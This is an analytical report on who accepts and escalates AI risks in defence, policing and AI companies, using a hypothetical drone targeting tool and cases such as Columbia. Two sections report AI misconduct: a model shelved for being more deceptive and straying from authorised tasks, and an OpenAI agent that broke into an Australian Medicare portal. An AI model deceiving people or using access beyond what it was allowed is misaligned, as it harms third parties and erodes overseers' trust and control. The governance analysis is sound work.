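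People also disagree about where the legal limits lie. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and would probably not withstand legal scrutiny. In November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new laws and an independent watchdog, which may replace some of these judgements with fixed rules. In the United States, the January strategy calls for contracts to permit "any lawful use" of AI. Nguyen points out that nobody has settled whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide where that limit lies.

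### Whose losses the calculation includes

A single total can hide that one group gains while another bears the risk. Suppose 50 of the 60 units of loss from an unfit drone tool would fall on villagers and only 10 on the brigade. A commander who counted only the brigade's losses would value fielding the tool in the quiet month at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6. Including the villagers' losses brings the value back to −4. Two commanders could use the same tests and arithmetic, and only the one who left out the villagers would field the tool.

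The National Physical Laboratory notes that a false match in a face search directly affects someone whose custody photograph is in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The testers also estimated the demographic mix of the top wrong matches, assuming that the people in police images had the same mix as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up about 9% of those wrong matches, although they made up about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29% of the wrong matches, compared with 69% of arrests.

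These people had little say in the choice. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, Home Office ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the data protection regulator learned of it more than a year later, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. JSP 815 asks defence bodies to tell trade union safety representatives about risks to the workforce, but villagers under the drones have no such representative.

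Asking every affected person for consent would be impractical, and in war often impossible. Assessors can still report gains and losses separately for each group, so that whoever is accountable for the outcome can see who would bear the losses. They can also ask someone outside the chain of command to check the losses of people who have no part in the decision. Neither step settles how much weight a commander should give a villager's life against a soldier's, but a commander who sees both figures has to make that judgement openly.

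### How exact the numbers need to be

Weighing these risks involves guesswork, even when nobody puts numbers on them. A commander who says "we can't wait" has judged that the gain justifies the risk, without saying how large the gain is. Numbers make such guesses explicit, but they can also make the result look more certain than it is. Nobody can measure a 20% chance that a system is unfit as exactly as a length, and it may seem absurd to score deaths and missed guns in the same units. A result of −4 is only as certain as the guesses behind it.

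It helps to test a range of probabilities. If the chance that the tool is unfit is between 10% and 30%, using it in the quiet month is worth between +3 and −11. The assessors do not know enough to recommend it, and more evidence could change the answer. Before an attack, the same range gives between +21 and +3, so using the tool is better than doing without it throughout the range. To change that conclusion, the commander would need to doubt something else, such as the loss of 60. If the loss were 120, using the tool would have no advantage at a 20% chance that it is unfit.

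The break-even figure is often easier to discuss than an estimate. An assessor who cannot defend "20%" may still be able to say whether the chance is above or below one in seven. If the assessors cannot agree even on that, the commander has a good reason to restrict the tool or test it further.

The same reasoning applies to the police figures. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory's rate for Black women is 9.9%, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate on similar images could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. For white women, the rate and its standard error are both about 0.1%. The widely reported ratio of almost 100 to one is therefore very uncertain. But even a rate of 5% for Black women would be far above the rate for white women, and police chiefs did not need the exact ratio to decide whether to keep the higher threshold.

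## Who may accept which risk

Once the risks have been weighed, someone needs the authority to accept the risk that remains. By then the drone tool's file may have a dozen signatures that mean different things. An assessor who warns the brigade that nobody has tried the tool in snow is *advising*, and is responsible for the quality of the advice. A safety board that signs the assurance case is *approving a document*, which confirms that the argument is complete and follows from the evidence. A risk owner who signs is *accepting a risk*, and is responsible if the tool sends artillery fire onto a farm.

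A well-argued case that the tool is too dangerous to use near villages deserves approval as a document, but it is also a good reason to refuse the risk. If the form has only a line marked "approved", the board and the commander may each think the other is accepting the risk.

### Letting the rating choose the rank

Armed forces usually decide who may accept a risk by rating it. Assessors list the ways a system could do harm. For each one, they rate how severe the harm would be and how likely it is with the planned controls in place. A matrix combines the two ratings into a level such as "medium" or "high". The level determines the lowest rank that may accept the residual risk.

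If serious risks need a more senior person's approval, a project manager with a deadline can't accept one alone. A more senior person can also do more about the risk, for example by paying for another control or cancelling the project. But senior people usually know less about the system and the place where it is used, so they depend on what more junior staff tell them.

### The American levels

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), has four severity categories. The worst, "catastrophic", includes any death. The probabilities below are the standard's example values over the life of a system, and the severity headings are shortened.

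| Probability | Death | Severe injury | Lost working days | Less than that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the engineering rules for buying defence systems, attaches a person to each level:

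- the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a service such as the Army, or the Defense Acquisition Executive above them, accepts high risks;
- an official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, accepts serious risks;
- the programme manager accepts medium and low risks.

The lead engineer must document these risk acceptances before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to the known hazards. Decisions to field a system must also address the status of every serious or high risk.

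All these officials belong to the organisation that buys the system, but other people will bear most of the harm. The U.S. Department of Defense therefore requires a *user representative* to concur formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. MIL-STD-882E defines this representative as a command or agency that represents the users or is responsible for those exposed to the risk, and places it at the same level as the person accepting the risk, so a captain could not concur on behalf of the troops with a decision by the Army's head of purchasing. The programme manager can accept medium and low risks without this agreement.

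In September 2026, the U.S. Department of War's list of current rules, *DoW Issuances*, still gave the 2020 date for the instruction, but the department's organisation is changing. Its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives officials called Portfolio Acquisition Executives the authority to direct programmes, move money and change a system's features to deliver on time and under budget. If these officials accept serious risks, they will also be responsible for the deadlines they might miss by refusing a risk, which makes the user representative's agreement more important. The standard may change too. In a 2024 briefing, DeLuca reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the assessment of MIL-STD-882E and set out steps towards a possible revision.

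### The British levels

British approvals for AI follow the same principle, but they cover *ethical risk*, which is broader than safety. It includes discrimination and loss of privacy, so a recruitment tool that could never injure anyone may still need approval from high up. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive known as JSP 936, sets these levels for each use of AI:

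| Residual ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the department's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A committee for the whole of defence, such as the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the MOD concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

The level of approval depends on the risk, not the price, so a cheap program could go to ministers even if its budget alone would never require it. Teams must assess the ethical risk at the start of a project and again when a material change alters the risk. If the brigade began to send flags to the artillery instead of to its reconnaissance staff, the earlier approval would probably no longer be enough.

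The published part of the directive leaves the definitions of the five ratings, and the numbers for impact and likelihood, to separate guidance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe an early toolkit, developed by Dstl, that begins with a quick triage and matches each risk to an approval level to show teams who needs to own the risk.

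Approval of the ethical risk does not replace other approvals. The Ministry of Defence says its general risk management rules and its safety rules still apply. The drone tool could therefore need separate decisions about ethical risk and safety, made by different people considering much the same harm.

### The drone tool under both systems

Suppose the brigade's analysts check 10,000 flags over the life of the tool. The 300 clean trials are consistent with an error rate of up to 1%, so up to 100 of those flags could put a false target on the map. Suppose also that the artillery fires on one target in 20, and that civilians die in one in ten of the attacks on false targets. With 100 false targets, the brigade would make an average of 0.5 fatal mistakes, with a 39% chance of at least one.

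The table adds two controls. A second sighting stops 99 out of 100 attacks on false targets, and a map boundary then confines the tool to farmland where such attacks are a tenth as likely to kill anyone. These figures are invented, and the British ratings are only plausible guesses.

| Use of the flags | Chance of a fatal mistake | US level and who accepts | Possible UK rating and who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
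| Artillery fires after one analyst's check | 39% | High: acquisition executive | Severe: Second Permanent Secretary or ministers |
| The same, after a second sighting | 0.5% | High: acquisition executive | Major: defence-wide committee |
| The same, over open farmland only | 0.05% | Serious: program executive officer level | Moderate: the Army |

In the American system, the second sighting removes almost 99% of the risk without changing who must accept it. The map boundary removes far less risk in absolute terms but moves the decision down a level because it brings the probability below 1 in 1,000. The level helps decide who should sign, but it is a poor measure of how much a control reduces risk.

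The ratings depend much more on the assumptions about second sightings and civilians than on the pessimistic failure rate. All three American levels stay the same if 0.3% of checked flags, instead of 1%, put a false target on the map. Field trials alone could not replace those assumptions, because the Army would need about 3,000 complete campaigns without a fatal mistake to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one was below 1 in 1,000.

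Because the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, MIL-STD-882E also classifies software by how much control it has over a hazard, and uses that class to set how much analysis and testing the software needs. For software that could contribute to a death, leaving that work unfinished counts as a high, serious or medium risk, depending on the class. The drone tool could arguably fit several classes. If assessors think it only informs the analyst, the unfinished work is a medium risk, which the programme manager may accept. If they think a mistake will go through unless the analyst reacts at once, it is a high risk. Much of the disagreement between assessors would be about how carefully tired analysts look at flags.

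The brigade commander still makes the decision under both approvals, and may narrow the approved conditions but not widen them. For example, the commander cannot drop the second sighting because the enemy is close and still rely on the old approval.

### What the Responsible AI Senior Officers answer for

The main job of the Ministry of Defence's Responsible AI Senior Officers is to make sure that each part of the Ministry has a working system for these decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) use the title "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer" for what was apparently the same post. By October 2025, 17 organisations had a Responsible AI Senior Officer, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency.

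The officers are responsible for governance, which includes overseeing training and delegating work to specialists. The people in charge of individual projects must tell their officer about any AI project of medium or high risk, though JSP 936 does not explain how "medium" and "high" fit its five-level scale. Each organisation's executive board sends the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

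The Ministry of Defence says the officers are not responsible for technical delivery, assurance of individual systems or operational deployment, and calls their role "strategic and facilitative". This is hard to reconcile with JSP 936, which requires the officer in an organisation that receives an AI system to understand and accept the risk of using it. The Army might receive dozens of systems, and its officer could not know them all well. The two documents would be consistent if the officer had to accept only that the Army has competent owners for the risks, but the wording of JSP 936 requires more than that.

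The Ministry's October 2025 report summarises the first annual statements. It describes the work as at a "formative stage" and finds that governance matches each organisation's current level of AI activity. Every statement reported a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, which the report calls the most significant challenge. Some technical experts were supporting the officers on top of their ordinary jobs. More than half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but this training alone does not teach people to judge a vehicle detector's test results.

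The report also finds that turning high-level policy into usable guidance for particular uses and operational contexts "remains an ongoing task". For the drone tool, the policy requires performance targets to suit the operating context. Guidance would have to specify, for instance, how many false targets a week are acceptable when flags go to the artillery. Without it, two brigades could rate the same use differently and ask different people to accept the risk. The officers favoured appointing Responsible AI Officers at working level, with a clear line to the senior officer, and early examples had gone well.

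These findings need some caution because the organisations assessed themselves and the Ministry that runs them published the summary. The Ministry has no obvious reason to exaggerate a shortage of experts, so that finding is more convincing than the finding that governance matches activity. The statements are annual, but the October 2025 report still appears to be the only public summary of them.

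The Pentagon has a similar shortage. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That month, officials told GAO that the department had 378 uses of AI. The office does not have to review every use in detail, since others own the risks, but three people cannot give much advice on 378 of them. GAO recommended that the Pentagon fill its workforce gaps and define the roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule of the forum meant to resolve problems with responsible AI.

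### Who decides on a release at an AI company

AI companies also limit who may accept a large risk, but they mostly don't assign larger risks to more senior people. Their published frameworks set capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards before release, but the same few people at the top usually make the final decision. The companies revise these frameworks often, so a version's date matters.

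The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates the roles most clearly. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person they designate, makes the final decision, which explicitly includes accepting any residual risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required an appropriate "corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate before general release, and gave several internal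 councils as examples. An outsider can tell which person would answer for a bad decision from OpenAI's text, but not from Google DeepMind's.

Under these arrangements, the chief executive answers for the company's revenue as well as its safety, and nobody with the standing of a user representative has to agree on behalf of the people exposed to the risk. The American military rules partly address this weakness. A company's board can overrule the chief executive, but only if it learns enough in time, and its members also have duties to the company.

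The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) tries to separate some of these interests. It is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security divides responsibility for "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect society as a whole, into four jobs:

- overseeing how the company manages the risks, which could go to a board committee;
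- owning the risks, which could go to the heads of research or product;
- supporting and monitoring the work, which could go to a chief risk officer;
- giving assurance that the process is adequate, which could go to the head of internal audit.

In the code's model arrangement, the executive who monitors the work must not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. The heads of research and product still own the risks, which makes sense because they can change the AI model. But they also have the most to gain from a release, so it matters a lot whether the monitors can stop them. The code requires companies to define in advance the level of risk they will accept and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, but it does not give the head of internal audit a veto.

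### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

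This is a good example of assurance that changed a decision. OpenAI had a release date and a commercial reason to keep it, but a test result could still stop the release. The tests therefore meet the criterion that Rae and Alexander's work suggests for any assurance activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which suggests that this was not an exception.

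It is less clear from the case who accepted or refused the risk. Jain gave the reason in public, but under the April 2025 framework the chief executive or a designate would make the final decision. The reports do not establish whether the safety staff recommended shelving the model and the chief executive agreed, or whether the company's rules required it. This matters for the next model because a chief executive who agreed this time might not agree when a competitor is ahead.

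The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Shelving a model is easier when a better one is nearly ready. A harder test would be a model that failed when no replacement was close to ready, or one that failed only narrowly.

### When the controls do not work as planned

The British approval level depends on the residual risk, so it is right only if the controls work. The American levels have the same problem whenever assessors count a planned control before anyone has seen it work. In the drone example, the lowest rating depends on a second sighting before every attack. If the brigade skipped this check one time in ten, the chance of a fatal mistake over open farmland would rise from 0.05% to about 0.5%. The American system would then class the risk as high instead of serious, and the wrong official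 would have accepted it. Skipping the check about one time in 100 would be enough to make the risk high.

A team in a hurry therefore has a reason to overstate its controls. Writing "an analyst will check every flag" takes little effort, and it can lower the risk rating enough to send the decision down to a friendlier or faster approver. That approver may never learn what the rating would be without that sentence.

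Rating the risk without controls would require ministers to approve trucks and ammunition stores as well as the drone tool, because almost anything an army owns could kill someone if nobody controlled it. Ministers would have less time for the hard cases, and teams would gain nothing in the approval process by adding a control. Residual risk is the better basis for choosing an approver, provided that the approver can see how much depends on each control.

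Assessors could rate the risk twice, once with all the controls working and once without the least reliable one. For the drone tool over open farmland, the chance of a fatal mistake is 0.05% with the second sighting and about 5% without it. If only a higher rank may accept the risk at the second rating, someone of that rank should at least see evidence that the control works, such as records of how often the brigade obtained a second sighting before firing. The acceptance could also lapse if the records showed that the brigade was skipping more than a stated share of second sightings. JSP 936 already requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. They should do the same when a control stops working, even if the software behaves exactly as it did in the trials.

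### Whether many signatures leave nobody responsible

The drone tool's British file could carry signatures from the project's senior owner, a safety manager, an ethics manager, a legal adviser, two Responsible AI Senior Officers, a defence-wide committee and the officers who hold safety duties. JSP 936 says that an AI system's behaviour is not solely the responsibility of its operator or duty holder, and requires the governance chain to identify the people responsible for each contributing factor. After a disaster, each signatory could truthfully say that others had also checked the tool.

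Having more reviewers can also make a review look more careful than it is. Suppose five people sign, each expecting the others to look closely, so that each has only a 20% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 67%. A single reviewer with an 80% chance would do better. If all five read the same two-page summary, their combined chance could be close to 20%, because they would all miss a flaw that the summary left out.

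The directive is right to divide responsibility for the work, because no single person is likely to know the training data, the law of armed conflict and the habits of farmers in the northern valley. If only the brigade commander were accountable, the engineer who left winter images out of the training data would not have to answer for that omission. One person can still be responsible for the final decision.

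JSP 936 partly provides for this by requiring someone to set out, for every agreed context of use, who is ultimately responsible and accountable for using the system. How well people follow the rule is harder to see from outside. According to UK Ministry of Defence minutes, members of its ethics panel suggested in December 2025 that the Ministry publish case studies showing who besides the Responsible AI Senior Officers makes decisions about AI.

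A simple form could keep the roles separate. Each adviser would sign for one stated question, such as whether the use is lawful or whether the tests covered winter, and the user's representative would state whether they agreed. One named person would then sign a sentence accepting the risk and stating the harm in plain words. For the drone tool over open farmland, it might read "I accept the risk that the brigade will kill a civilian because of a false flag, which I understand to be about 1 in 2,000 if we obtain a second sighting before every attack". Someone unwilling to sign that sentence has probably not accepted the risk, even if they have approved everything else.

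## How risk information travels up an organisation, and where it stops

Nobody can accept a risk they haven't heard about. Suppose the brigade's analysts notice in January that the drone tool is missing guns in snow. The commander can stop using it in the northern valley, but only someone with more authority can pay the contractor to retrain it or set limits for other brigades, and that person has to hear about the problem first. *Elevation*, also called escalation or referral, is passing a risk to a higher level because it exceeds the authority, competence or resources of the person holding it.

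### When British staff must elevate a risk

Under the September 2026 edition of JSP 815, the Ministry of Defence requires the people in charge of an activity to elevate a safety risk in any of these cases:

- the risk is higher than they have authority to accept;
- they cannot make it both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable;
- they are unsure whether the current controls are adequate.

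Staff should also elevate a risk when a control stops working, or when new information or a change in operations makes harm more likely or more severe. For AI, the rule about doubtful controls is probably the most useful. The brigade's analysts could elevate a risk if they doubted whether their own checks could catch what the tool missed, without having to prove that the tool fails in snow.

The rules also require leaders to be actively involved in managing elevated risks, and each main part of defence must ensure that people review, act on and track these risks. Recording each decision and the reasons for it is recommended but not required. An army could therefore track the snow problem for a year without anyone writing down why a general accepted it. The Ministry of Defence wants elevation to be timely and action prompt, but sets no deadline for either. Its elevation rules also do not require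 anyone to tell the analysts what happened to their warning.

Few risks reach the Defence Board, which oversees risk for the whole department. The most senior leader in each main part of defence must agree a list of its top safety risks, which the organisation must review at least every quarter. A central safety team collates the lists for the Board and looks for risks that appear on several organisations' registers. If the Army and the Royal Air Force each recorded the drone tool's trouble with snow as a modest local problem, the team could recognise that the problem was larger, provided both had described it in similar terms. Urgent risks have an exceptional route, because a warning in early January might otherwise wait until the end of March.

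The Ministry grades how well each part of defence elevates risks. The top grade requires robust evidence that staff regularly monitor whether the procedures work. One easy check could be to send a realistic test warning from a brigade and time how long it takes to arrive.

### What staff must write on a referral form

Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), which buys and supports equipment for the British armed forces, has a standard form for referring serious risks. Its *Equipment Safety and Environmental Protection (SEP) Risk Referral* (2024) makes the process compulsory for "Class A" risks, which DE&S considers intolerable unless there are exceptional reasons for the activity. Staff may also use the form for lesser risks.

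The team responsible for the equipment describes the hazard, its severity and probability, and the controls already in place. It must then list the risk reductions it has *not* made, how much each would have helped, and why it rejected them, including any cost-benefit analysis. It also describes the operational consequences of restricting or withdrawing the equipment. For the drone tool, one rejected reduction might be retraining on winter footage, which would cut missed vehicles in snow from 40% to 15% but would take four months and cost £400,000, for which there is no budget this year. This entry shows a general what the money would buy, whereas "high risk, controls in place" alone would leave little to decide.

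The form then goes up through a series of *duty holders*, the commanders who answer for risks to life in the activities they control. Each duty holder may choose from a short list of options.

| Level | Options on the form |
|---|---|
| DE&S director | Recommend withdrawal, find money for a fix, or refer the risk |
| Delivery duty holder | The same |
| Operating duty holder | Stop the use until there is a fix, change how people use the equipment, tolerate the risk within their authority, or refer it on operational grounds |
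| Senior duty holder | Stop the use, change it, or continue and inform ministers |
| Minister | Agree or disagree that operational need justifies the risk |

The first two levels have no box for tolerating the risk, so a director short of money has to pass the problem on. The minister's two options are oddly weak. Work on reducing the risk continues under both, but neither is an instruction to stop using the equipment.

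DE&S also requires staff to report the original likelihood and severity alongside the risk class, because the services use different matrices. This guards against losing information when one organisation converts another's rating into its own. It also tells anyone who thinks that others are not taking a credible risk seriously to report it "to any level at any time". In principle, an engineer who meets resistance can therefore bypass the form.

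### Why people hold back bad news

The first obstacle is that people dislike giving bad news, even when they did not cause it. In Rosen and Tesser's *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), participants learned that another person needed to phone home about either good or bad news, and they passed on the good news more fully than the bad. Psychologists call this the *mum effect*.

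Employees who report a problem also have to keep working with the person they told. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss at least once. Many feared being seen as negative or damaging a relationship, and some thought speaking up would change nothing. Fear of punishment was only one of several reasons, so a rule against retaliation would not have been enough to get all of them to speak up. The sample is small, and the 85% includes anyone who had felt this way even once in their career, so it does not show how often people withhold any particular warning.

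Research on project reports gives a better idea of how often managers distort what they report. For *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed project managers about their reports to senior management. The managers biased their reports 60% of the time, making about 40% of all reports too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. Using a model that also allowed for managers' honest mistakes about their own projects, the researchers estimated that only 10% to 15% of the biased reports were accurate. In those, a pessimistic bias happened to cancel out a mistake.

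The survey found no significant difference between high-risk and low-risk projects in how candidly people reported, so senior managers cannot assume that people are more candid when more is at stake. The respondents were software managers describing their own habits, and a safety engineer might report more candidly. But the team delivering the drone tool would report on its progress in much the same way, to people who control its budget.

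Blame makes this worse. If an analyst who reports a missed gun has to explain why he missed it too, he has a reason to wait and see if anyone else noticed. Warnings can also get lost in summaries without anyone wanting to hide them. Each person who shortens a report cuts whatever seems least important, and someone doing this in July may cut "not tested in snow" because snow is months away.

### What four levels do to a warning

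Small losses at each level add up. Suppose a warning has to pass through four levels, and the person at each level passes it on with probability 0.8. It reaches the top with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With a second, independent route of the same length, the chance that at least one copy arrives rises to 1 − (1 − 0.41)², or about 65%.

This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, that every level is equally reliable, that a warning arrives either intact or not at all, and that the two routes share no people or documents. In practice, both routes often start with the same engineer. If that engineer is the first level on both, the chance of arrival falls from 65% to 61%. If both routes also rely on the same misleading summary, the second may barely raise the chance of arrival.

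Other changes would help about as much as a second route. If the chain were cut from four levels to two, the message would arrive 64% of the time, and if every level were 90% reliable, it would arrive 66% of the time. Of the options calculated, a short second route helps most. If the engineer could also write straight to the top, and that message got through 80% of the time regardless of what happened to the first, at least one copy would arrive 88% of the time.

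The calculation shows that an organisation can lose most of its warnings even when everyone in the chain passes on most of what they receive. The 0.8 is invented, so the 41% is not a measurement of a real army.

### The foam strike on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Sixteen days earlier, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing. NASA's engineers saw the strike on film the next day and spent much of the flight trying to find out how much damage it had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) describes what happened to their concern.

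The engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. The inquiry identified three separate requests, one from the group that studied the launch film and two from members of the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the damage. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, sent his request to a manager in the engineering directorate instead of through the channel for mission operations. As a result, shuttle managers thought the images were something engineers would like to have, and did not realise the engineers considered them urgent.

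Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a requirement for the images, and none knew of one. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and NASA withdrew the request it had made to the Defense Department. Rocha then drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

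The team completed its analysis without the images and presented it on 24 January. One slide had a reassuring title about conservatism in the test data. Near the bottom, in smaller type, it gave the volume of the foam that hit the wing as about 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test pieces as 3 cubic inches, a 640-fold difference. A manager heard the presentation and summarised it aloud to the Mission Management Team, which accepted that the strike did not endanger the flight. The inquiry observed that as information moves up a hierarchy, "key explanations and supporting information is filtered out".

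Slides and misdirected emails explain only part of this. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers already thought of it as a maintenance problem. The usual rule was to prove the shuttle safe, but the engineers found that they had to prove it unsafe, which they could not do without images. Even a better slide might not have persuaded people so sure of the answer. The British rule that doubt about a control is reason enough to elevate a risk would have helped more, because the engineers had plenty of doubt and would not have needed proof.

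Better communication might have saved the crew. At the inquiry's request, NASA studied whether the shuttle Atlantis could have rescued them. It concluded that a rescue would have been difficult but feasible if managers had recognised the damage early in the flight. The inquiry's recommendations included a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme.

### Three months from an Australian breach to the prime minister's office

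Warnings can also stop between organisations. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI used an AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of the breach in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament.

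| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, on or slightly before 12 August. Its staff found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions" of runs. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened that stage, though better monitoring might have.

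OpenAI's staff then knew of the breach for about a month before they told the victim. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had planned to give agencies a detailed account after its investigation, and now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting has some merit, because a vague or mistaken warning can waste an agency's time, but this vulnerability was real, as Services Australia confirmed in September. For weeks, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the agency did not know it should close. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have brought the email forward by 26 days.

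The email went to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff checked it once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They spent the next few days checking that the weakness existed, as they would with any tip-off. They told the national signals intelligence agency on 15 September. Nobody told the prime minister's office, the country's cyber security coordinator or its AI Safety Institute until the 19th.

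The people who read the email seem to have treated it as a report of a software flaw. It was also news that an American company's AI had broken into a government system by itself, which mattered to people who had no interest in the flaw. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, similarly found that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks, and that uncertainty about whether this incident was new delayed discussion of its wider implications. The review also found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

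The direct harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. He called the impact "relatively minor" but the delay utterly unacceptable. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also objected to how long OpenAI had taken. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to disclose such incidents. After a more damaging breach, the same delays could have done serious harm.

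### A Pentagon forum that stopped meeting

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council is a standing group in which staff from across the department are meant to discuss and resolve AI problems. Officials told GAO's auditors that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because of other priorities. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the auditors' October report at length, says that officials from four parts of the department ran into problems during the gap that "would have benefited from collaboration". For example, the Air Force struggled to find out what others were doing while it built its own oversight structure.

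The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting out its roles, responsibilities or meeting schedule, and the auditors warn that it could lapse again. The office that runs it is short of staff, as Oliverio reported, and its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the seven vacant posts during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The Pentagon has agreed with the recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing.

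The reorganisation also moved the office down the hierarchy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but since August 2025 the office has sat under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. If each level has a 0.8 chance of passing a warning on, the invented figure used here, one extra level cuts the warning's chance of reaching the top by a fifth. However, an office closer to the engineers may hear about problems earlier.

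GAO does not identify a specific warning that was lost because of this. It surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use in each, and says the results do not generalise. Nine of the ten had at least taken steps to set up their own oversight bodies, and much of the work may therefore continue without the council. Without it, however, they lack a regular way to learn that another service has already met the same problem.

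### Four remedies compared

Working-level AI officers shorten the first step. An analyst who has doubts about the drone tool can talk to someone in the same building who understands it and knows where to send the concern. The Ministry of Defence's evidence for these officers is that its own organisations view them favourably, and it gives no count of the problems found. If an officer reports to the commander who wants the tool, the officer may also keep quiet, for the same reasons as the analyst.

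Incident reporting has a longer record, which shows that it can miss most harm. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared patient records with hospitals' own reports and found that the reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Staff often didn't report an event because they didn't think it was reportable. A brigade could have the same problem if analysts regard a missed gun as a normal part of the job.

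Good leadership can raise the number of reports. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found that hospital units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork more highly had higher recorded rates of medication errors. Edmondson concluded that staff in these units were probably more willing to report errors, not that they made more of them. The study covered only eight units, but it gives good reason not to reward a brigade for reporting no incidents. US aviation encourages reports by limiting penalties. NASA collects confidential safety reports for the regulator, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty.

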